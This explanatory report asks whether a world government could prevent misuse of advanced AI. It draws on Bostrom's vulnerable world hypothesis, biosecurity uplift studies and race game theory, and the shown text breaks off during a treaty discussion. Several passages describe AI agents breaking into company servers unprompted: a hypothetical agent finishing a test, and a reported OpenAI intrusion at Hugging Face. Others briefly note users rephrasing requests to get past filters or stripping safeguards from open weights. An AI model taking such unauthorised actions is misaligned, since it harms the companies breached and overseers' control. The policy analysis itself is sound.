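# Could a single world government prevent the misuse of advanced AI?

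## What is meant by a single global government and by misuse of AI

A world government is a single political authority that makes binding rules for the whole world and can enforce them against states and individuals. Emperors, popes and philosophers have proposed one since ancient times, most often as a cure for war. More recently, some writers have argued that if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to help a small group kill on a vast scale, only an authority with worldwide reach could stop everybody who might try. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers whether some attainable technology, possibly AI, may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He left the question open. Critics reply that criminals, terrorists, privacy activists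 and secret state programmes would get round the controls. Others worry more about how the authority itself would use those controls.

People on all sides of the debate use both terms loosely. "World government" can mean anything from a stronger United Nations to a global police force, and "misuse" can mean anything from forging a voice message to engineering a plague.

### Who can compel whom

*World Government* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the term as any scheme that unites humankind under one common political authority. This includes Dante's universal emperor, who would have judged disputes between kings but left them on their thrones. Modern theorists set stricter tests. Richard Falk, who thinks humane governance is possible without a world government, gave four minimum features for one: compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes under law, complete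 disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature backed by enforcement, and some centralised leadership. Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, required only a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

Disarmament and a monopoly on organised violence would restrain states and their armies, but a private individual with a computer may also misuse AI. A world authority could disarm every army and still leave each country's police to decide what residents may run on their computers at home. To prevent AI misuse, a world government would therefore need authority over individuals as well as states.

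States that sign a treaty make promises to one another, and no higher power can enforce them. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes thought such leagues lawful and useful for as long as they lasted. Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states that would likewise not have sought the powers of a state. If a member breaks its promise, the others can protest, retaliate or leave. Private citizens answer only to the laws their own government passes and enforces. Some schemes provide for stronger enforcement. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed an irrevocable alliance of European princes who would jointly make war on any member that defied their congress. The alliance could have coerced a king, but it would have had no police to enforce its decisions on his subjects.

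A specialised agency adds inspectors to a treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines one for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, among its precedents. It would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Inspectors of this kind can look, measure and report within limits that the inspected state has accepted, but governments decide whether to punish violations. The paper lists how to get states to take part among the main open questions. A world government would not face this problem in the same form, because its rules would also bind the unwilling.

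A dominant superpower can compel other states without any common law. Bostrom points out that, for his purposes, it would in theory be enough for one country to become so powerful that it could impose a safety scheme on all the others in an emergency. That country would control individuals abroad mostly through their governments, which it would have to threaten, bribe or replace. Export controls are similar but milder. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China without needing China's consent.

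"Singleton" is a wider term than any of these. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would all qualify. So would a universal moral code that its followers enforced by favouring one another, even though everyone would be compelling everyone else without a government in the ordinary sense.

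Bostrom treats world government as one type of singleton, but not every world government would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and presumably also if it could not put down a serious rebellion. Even a secure singleton could miss crimes too small to threaten it, just as a stable national state faces no rival on its own territory but still fails to prevent many murders. A supreme authority would therefore not necessarily stop the misuse of AI.

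No body with the powers of a world government over AI exists. The 2012 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that world government has arguably never existed. The 2021 revision adds that some theorists see one emerging in global capitalism, but their claim is about markets and the institutions that protect them. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found that international bodies were building consensus on AI and drafting early standards, with little oversight or certification to back them up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that management of AI risks was still largely voluntary, though a few regulatory regimes had begun to turn parts of it into law.

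### What counts as misuse

In this report, misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar category, which it separates from malfunctions, where a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, and from systemic risks such as job losses, which come from widespread use. It classes loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, as a malfunction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause instead. It treats malicious use as intentional, a race between companies or armies as structural, a leak or a botched test as accidental, and a "rogue" AI pursuing its own goals as an internal fault of the technology.

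The argument for a world authority rests on the most serious misuse of AI, where one act might kill thousands or millions. Documented misuse today includes voice-cloning scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. These can ruin a victim's life, but ordinary criminal law already deals with them, if imperfectly.

A terrorist who asks a model to help plan an attack is misusing it from the first request, before anyone is harmed. That timing matters for preventing the attack rather than punishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues open their discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The cult had no AI, and it is uncertain how much current models would help a similar group. In 2025 several developers added safeguards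 to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, though this is weaker evidence than showing that they would.

The terrorist may also have had unwitting suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that openly releases an AI system with biological skills, hoping to save lives, and inadvertently helps someone who wants to build a weapon. The team was reckless at worst. Only the person who built the weapon misused the system, but a rule meant to stop him would probably have to restrain the researchers first.

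A government that uses AI to repress its citizens is a harder case, chiefly because the conduct may be legal where it happens. Officials who direct a model to find dissidents so that the police can jail them meet the definition, because they use the model deliberately and the jailing is their purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues also put censorship and mass surveillance under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malicious use into criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, and has no separate heading there for state repression. The wider definition applies to national and global governments alike. Under a definition that covered only private persons and outlaw groups, an authority with total control of the technology could never be guilty of misuse.

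The last case is an AI agent that breaks into a company without being told to. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a computer, to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to finish a test, and it breaks into another firm's servers because the answer is there. Nobody intended the break-in, so this is a malfunction, and it becomes a loss of control only if nobody can stop the agent. If the engineer had ordered the break-in, it would be misuse. If someone deliberately releases an agent knowing that nobody will be able to stop it, that is both misuse and a loss of control.

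An intrusion that someone asked an AI to carry out may look the same to the victim as one the AI carried out unprompted. Investigators can tell the two apart only from instructions and logs. A regime that watches for people with bad intentions would miss the unprompted kind, but limits on who may build or run powerful systems could affect both.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To make one, developers link thousands of specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. The chips are housed in a data centre, a building full of networked computers that uses a great deal of electricity. A handful of firms dominate key steps in producing the chips (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance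 of Artificial Intelligence*).

Training turns compute and data into a model. The model is a network of nodes, and each connection between them has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network processes an example, such as a passage of text, and produces an output. An algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. These adjustments, repeated over billions or trillions of examples, encode patterns in language, images or code that the network can apply to new material. This main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A later stage, which needs less compute and more human labour, adapts the model to particular uses and trains it to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

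Training a model produces a file containing its weights. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can copy the model and run it without repeating the training.

Running a finished model is called inference, and it happens each time a user types a question and the model computes an answer. One trained model can run as many copies at once, and each copy uses far less compute than training did. "Reasoning" models need somewhat more compute for inference because they generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, but the gap is still large. This matters for control because training needs an industrial site that is hard to hide, while the harmful act takes place during inference. Sastry and colleagues similarly contrast chips, which are physical and can be withheld by a seller, with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share at almost no cost.

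Much then depends on who holds the weights. Many companies keep them private and let customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The model runs on the company's servers, and customers receive only its answers. The company can therefore screen requests, keep records, close an account and repair a fault for every user at once. Users still sometimes get harmful answers past its filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller parts, but the company controls access to the model, and a government knows where to find the company.

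An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. People often call such models open source, though most developers hold back the training data and code. Publishing the weights lets researchers examine the model, hospitals run it without sending patient records to another firm, and speakers of neglected languages adapt it to their needs. It also lets users train away the safeguards on private machines that no company monitors, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft could likewise put a private model beyond its developer's control, though the thieves might not share it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

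### Three ways a control can fail

A state can defeat a ban on a dangerous use of AI by refusing to sign it, by withdrawing after signing, or by signing and cheating in secret. It may do so without wishing anyone harm. Bostrom imagines a country that declines to monitor its people closely because it values freedom or because its constitution protects privacy. He argues that if a single malicious act could kill billions, the rest of the world could not accept even one such hold-out.

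Private evasion can defeat the rule even when every government keeps its promises. Evasion means breaking a rule and getting away with it, whether by hiding, copying, smuggling or moving out of reach. If a hosting site deletes an open-weight model, casual users may give up, but motivated ones can look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Determined actors, who keep trying to obtain or use forbidden AI despite the risk of punishment, matter most here. How much evasion a rule can tolerate depends on the harm. Stopping 99 of every 100 offenders would be a great success against fraud but might not be enough against people trying to start a plague.

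Finally, the controller can abuse its power. Bostrom calls a world order under one government a system with a "single point of failure", because a faction that captured the government might never again allow an alternative. In his earlier note on singletons, he explains that a badly run country today loses ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, foreign ideas seep in, and other states may intervene. A badly run world government would face none of these pressures, because there would be no states outside it. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute, whoever does the governing, so the danger also exists on a smaller scale.

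A world government would affect these failures to different degrees. By definition, it could overrule a state that openly refused to comply, so that state would have to rebel or conceal its activity. The definition gives it no comparable advantage over a private person who hides, and the damage from abuse would grow with the government's reach. Secret state programmes fall between the categories. A government that hides a data centre from treaty inspectors is defecting, whereas regional officials who did the same under a world government would be evading the law, with more money and better cover than almost any criminal.

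## The argument for a world authority over dangerous technology

The case for a world authority depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without one. Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention and can't be put back once drawn. People have mostly drawn white balls, which do good, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

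### A nuclear bomb that anyone could build

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear physics. In 1933, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that people could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

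In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, some of the researchers it dismisses will work out why and talk. Foreign scientists will also make the discovery independently. The government can try to confiscate the ingredients, but modern life depends on metal, and people would keep finding bits of glass for years. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens to destroy many cities, while governments respond with paid informers, police raids on homes and summary executions. He calls this the optimistic version, since in the pessimistic one societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

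Real nuclear weapons are hard to make, so the story cannot show that a black ball exists. But it does show that physicists deserve little credit for the escape, because they learned how hard a bomb was to build only after they had thought of one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping forbidden acts before they happen. To meet Bostrom's standard, the police would have to make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.

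Global governance is also limited, because no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Most people pursue money, status or comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits" the semi-anarchic condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.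 The Great Depression, by comparison, shrank the world economy by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and output had regained most of the lost ground several years later.

Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below human extinction. He wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thought that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. No recorded misuse of AI comes close to this threshold, so the argument for policing AI worldwide has to rest on what future systems may make possible.

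### Where the misuse of AI fits

A "Type-1 vulnerability", in Bostrom's terms, exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, make devastation extremely likely. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it needs to be to qualify, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become a much worse problem, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

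Wider access to a dangerous technology increases the risk of misuse even if people become no more destructive. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is destructive enough that no punishment would deter them, which in today's world would be over 8,000 people. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of people willing to build a certain weapon would be 0.01 if only 10,000 specialists could build it, but 1,000 if a billion people could. The obvious example for AI is a terrorist who uses a model to help make a plague.

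In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which neither side could protect its missiles and submarines, so whichever side struck first would survive and the other would not. Ordinary leaders might then attack out of fear. He lists AI, biological weapons and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that could create similar pressures. A government that used AI to launch such an attack would be misusing it, whatever its reasons.

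None of Bostrom's own examples of AI as a vulnerability involve misuse. In one, the leading developer in a race towards superintelligence has to launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to a less careful rival, but nobody in the race intends harm. Applying the hypothesis to terrorists with chatbots therefore extends it beyond the AI cases he discussed in 2019, although his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability plainly covers that use.

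A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a planet that warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. An AI counterpart might be so much fraud or fabricated video that nobody could trust a record or a voice. The astronomer Milan Ćirković mentions a related possibility in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, where new technology could distort public discussion worldwide, like today's deepfakes taken much further. Harm that builds up slowly leaves time to punish offenders afterward, and society can tolerate a few who escape, so preventing it calls more for agreement between governments than for watching every individual.

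### Why milder remedies might not be enough

Bostrom accepts that secrecy, controls on materials and the threat of punishment all reduce some dangers, but he argues that none of them would protect civilisation against every kind of black ball.

Secrecy fails when other people can rediscover the idea. Scientists have also been poor at keeping secrets. Szilard persuaded some physicists to hold back their papers on fission, but others objected. American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists' dispute over whether to publish certain findings on bird flu may have drawn more attention to the findings than publication alone would have. Bostrom concedes that this record is biased, since nobody hears about the secrets scientists kept.

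Controls on materials work well for enriched uranium because it is scarce, but they would not work for a common material such as glass. Deterrence depends on offenders fearing punishment, so an attacker who expects to die may go ahead even if he is certain the police will identify him.

Governments and scientists could also hold back dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones, a strategy Bostrom calls differential technological development. For example, a vaccine platform is more useful if it arrives before a new method of making viruses than after. But if the means of destruction stay much easier to develop than the means of defence, this strategy only delays the danger.

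That leaves preventive policing, in which the authorities notice someone preparing an attack and step in before it happens. This is more feasible if the preparations take a long time, are easy to see and look different from innocent work. In Bostrom's most extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a device that watches and listens to them. He argues that governments would need to build such a system in advance and keep it on standby, because a dangerous discovery might give them only hours or days of warning.

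National police forces could in principle do all this, but every state would have to take part, so Bostrom would not accept a single hold-out. He compares such a country, however admirable in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Laboratory security already has a mild form of this problem, because countries have different rules for vetting staff who handle dangerous pathogens and a bad actor can look for the laxest. The need for every state to take part moves the argument from stronger policing to an authority above states. That step is sound for a weapon that one small group could use against the whole world, but much less compelling for harms that stay local, where a careless state mostly endangers itself.

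Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers his argument as a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, which means that other reasons may outweigh it. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the gravest disputes between states, and it does not require a world tax or a world parliament. He would begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer monitoring of their suppliers.

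Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government, including tyranny, on the grounds that people already know them well. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post on an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper. Hanson argued that if Bostrom looks for unfamiliar advantages of stronger government, somebody should look equally hard for unfamiliar disadvantages. He also warned that extreme and unlikely cases make a poor basis for policy, because people can invent them to support either side.

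### How far current AI helps an attacker

Bostrom's argument would apply to AI misuse if AI made mass harm easy for people who could not otherwise cause it. Researchers call such help "uplift", meaning how much better a person does with AI than without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes uplift in knowledge from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory. Scientists learn much of this practical skill through years of work and do not write it all down.

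AI models have overtaken specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions matched to their expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. The research group METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts in their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55 to 61 per cent, but that novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28 per cent. Much of the models' knowledge evidently does not reach their users.

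The 28 per cent comes from a study in which Scale Labs, the research division of an American AI firm, worked with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and university researchers. Non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several of its tests. However, all the work took place on computers. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so they still got most answers wrong with AI.

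The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 of them the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

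The study mainly measured whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

AI looked more helpful on smaller measures. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

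So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that the models had no large effect, but leaves the exact size open.

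Unlike the volunteers, a real attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting notice and combine the separate steps into one project. But the volunteers had only eight weeks, could not study at home and presumably cared less about the outcome than a fanatic would. The average novice may also be the wrong person to measure, since a Type-1 catastrophe could begin with the most capable member of the residual. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, they found that people who used the models more were no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that persistence with a chatbot does not make up for inexperience.

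It is not clear why the models helped so little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description. But the models were also often wrong, especially about which DNA fragments and reagents to use. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later reviewed the transcripts and found frequent errors, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Better models could correct the bad advice much sooner than they could replace practice, so a trial with 2026 models might have a different result.

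People who already know biology can get more out of a chatbot. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) recounts a New York Times report in which experts who test models for AI companies had obtained detailed and alarming answers, some to questions they had not asked. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. An expert can tell a good answer from a plausible mistake, which the novices in the trial struggled to do. This suggests that the earliest serious danger may come from trained people rather than the general public. There are fewer of them, which makes the result of Bostrom's multiplication less alarming and background checks more useful.

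Violent groups have already begun to misuse AI at a lower level. University of Cambridge research from July 2026 found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts by people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. *New York Times*, the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of an analysis by that newspaper, adds that some recent requests about pathogens seem to have come from state laboratories abroad. If so, the danger from those requests comes from governments rather than lone attackers. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judges that today's chatbots have a fairly limited net effect on biological risk, but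 the article says this may change as developers improve models built specifically for biology.

Those models are advancing quickly. In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that researchers had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses attack *E. coli*, not people, and the researchers were specialists. But a relatively small model can do such work with good biological data, so a rule that covered only the largest general-purpose systems could miss it.

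AI has gone further in computer intrusion than in biology. The Irish Times reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. This was a malfunction rather than misuse, but a person who got past the safeguards could presumably use the same skill deliberately. A policy specialist at the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that he expected a comparable shock in biology, or possibly a real large-scale biological attack, within a year. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for that forecast, because breaking into a company requires no laboratory. Even a long series of such break-ins would fall far short of halving the world economy for a decade.

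### How many people would try

Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

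Kelly's claim looks too strong, since a lone pilot can deliberately crash a full airliner. Sandberg's observation is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the claim that the danger from individuals has been rising steadily for centuries. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, because his black ball is a sudden break with the past. In his imaginary 1933, a chart of small-group violence would have shown nothing unusual until someone set off the first device.

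Even so, terrorists kill far fewer people than they could with ordinary means. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why terrorism is so rare. He answers that most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise or resources to build a biological weapon.

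His two explanations have different implications for AI. Giving everyone a skilled assistant would change little if attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants mass death, but it could be disastrous if they are rare because the people who want mass death lack skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears the disastrous outcome because anyone can rent a powerful AI, which would give malicious people of average ability expertise they now lack. Seth Donoughe, a researcher at SecureBio, told TIME that a lack of expertise was one of the main reasons past attempts to make biological weapons had failed.

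Some groups have certainly had the motive. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Hackers have also disabled city services for ransom, and others have caused serious damage out of ideology or curiosity. Bostrom takes this as a sign that people will do harm for many reasons when it is easy, though he adds that far fewer would use a nuclear weapon. But many violent groups want to rule somewhere afterwards. Boko Haram's use of chatbots shows that militants will adopt the technology, but it is little evidence that they would release a plague that would kill their own supporters. Nobody has a good count of the people who would do such a thing, and Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is a plausible guess.

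Ćirković argues that researchers should study these people instead of treating them as a fixed quantity. He suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of them, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye's father to death and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilisation to invade. Ćirković would therefore oppose totalitarianism and try to deradicalise its victims and followers. He warns that worldwide surveillance could drift towards totalitarianism and so create more of the people it was meant to stop.

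His evidence for the size of the effect is thin, because a character in a novel cannot show how many real people have taken the same path. The warning about surveillance still matters, because preventive policing has to deal with any enemies it creates. Ćirković also wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can look for black balls before anyone draws them. He presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies, and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world.

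Bostrom had already estimated in 2019 that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would require one attacker or hundreds acting separately. Bostrom therefore treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so that the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000.

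He does not spell out the calculation, but a simple version reproduces his range. Suppose the residual contains 1,000 people, all of whom can get the technology. Halving that number to 500 averts devastation only if it would have taken more than 500 attackers and no more than 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, that interval covers about 0.30 orders of magnitude (the logarithm of 2) out of the three between 1 and 1,000, so the risk falls by 0.30/3, or 10 per cent. With a million people in the residual there are six orders of magnitude, and halving the residual reduces the risk by 5 per cent. For the 8,000 people implied by one in a million, the reduction is just under 8 per cent.

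These results depend on the possibility that a weapon would need only one or a few attackers. If devastation took at least 100 attackers, halving a residual of 8,000 people would cut the risk by about 16 per cent. Ćirković suspects that even Type-1 attacks would need some minimum number of people and some coordination between them. A smaller residual would then reduce the risk further, because its members would find it harder to meet.

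Bostrom is pessimistic about changing who has destructive motives, except when a dangerous technology is new. At that stage, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it, and employers could make a real difference for a few years by screening them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now do something similar with their trusted access programmes, vetting users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. Such screening works only while the companies control who can run the models.

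## What one government would add to treaties, deterrence and defence

A company can screen only its own customers, and a national police force can act only on its own territory. Bostrom's argument requires wider powers, but not a particular institution to hold them. Somebody must be able to inspect any place where people might build a forbidden system, stop the work before they finish, and arrest those responsible wherever they live. A world government would have all three powers, but a treaty, an alliance or a single strong state might have enough of them to make a world government unnecessary. Each alternative must be able to stop both states that break their promises and private people who evade the rules.

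### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Suppose states A and B can each either race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. The table shows both states' scores for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A scores 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, ranks the outcomes for a state in the same order: secretly dashing ahead is best, followed by mutual restraint, a race, and being the only one to hold back.

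An enforcing authority changes the scores. If it finds a racing state with probability *p* and makes that state lose *F* points, racing costs *pF* points on average. Racing gains a state only one point in the first table, so any *pF* above 1 makes restraint the better choice. With a *pF* of 2, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

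Each state now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. But if inspectors found only one secret project in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points, far more than a lone winner could gain. A state that won the race might also be too strong for anybody to punish. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. The authority would therefore have to shut a project down early rather than rely on a large fine afterwards.

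*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is dangerous enough, racing alone might be worth only 2.5 points, so A would prefer to hold back as long as it expected B to do the same. Both would still race if they distrusted each other, because neither wants to be the only one holding back. States in a trust dilemma need reliable information about each other more than they need a global police force.

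*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a formula for telling the two situations apart. Mutual restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth *U*, *D* is the probability that the race ends in disaster, and *W* is the chance that the state that cheats first wins. Restraint is stable if *U* × (1 − *D*) × *W* is less than 1. With a *U* of 4 and a *W* of 0.6, a 10 per cent risk of disaster gives 2.16, so a state does better by cheating. A 60 per cent risk gives 0.96, so restraint is just stable. Above 75 per cent, even a state that was certain to win would do worse by cheating. The paper puts this threshold at 1/*U*, which would be 25 per cent here, but that does not follow from its inequality.

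Leaders act on the danger they perceive. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be. Two nearly level states both race if they fear defeat more than disaster. If both fear disaster enough, they pause without enforcement. The cases in between are the trust dilemma and one in which the leading state pauses while the state behind races to overtake it.

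Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of disaster is growing, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers and polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence about the public and some scientists, but weak evidence about the few officials who would decide whether to pause.

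### No safe haven

These models describe governments that want to win a race. A government may also tolerate private misuse because most of the victims live elsewhere. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's population earned $1 billion a year by hosting AI firms that never check their customers, and the resulting crimes cost the world $20 billion a year. If the harm were spread evenly across the world's population, the country would suffer $200 million of it and come out $800 million ahead.

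A world government would have to take the whole $20 billion into account. It could apply one law everywhere and arrest a suspect without asking another state to extradite him. Its local officials might still take bribes or lack the staff to investigate, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Countries could also close the haven by agreeing on minimum standards, but the more of them complied, the more business would move to any country that refused.

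### A verified treaty or a dominant superpower

Under a verified treaty, states promise to limit their AI development and let one another check that they have. Gan examines Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

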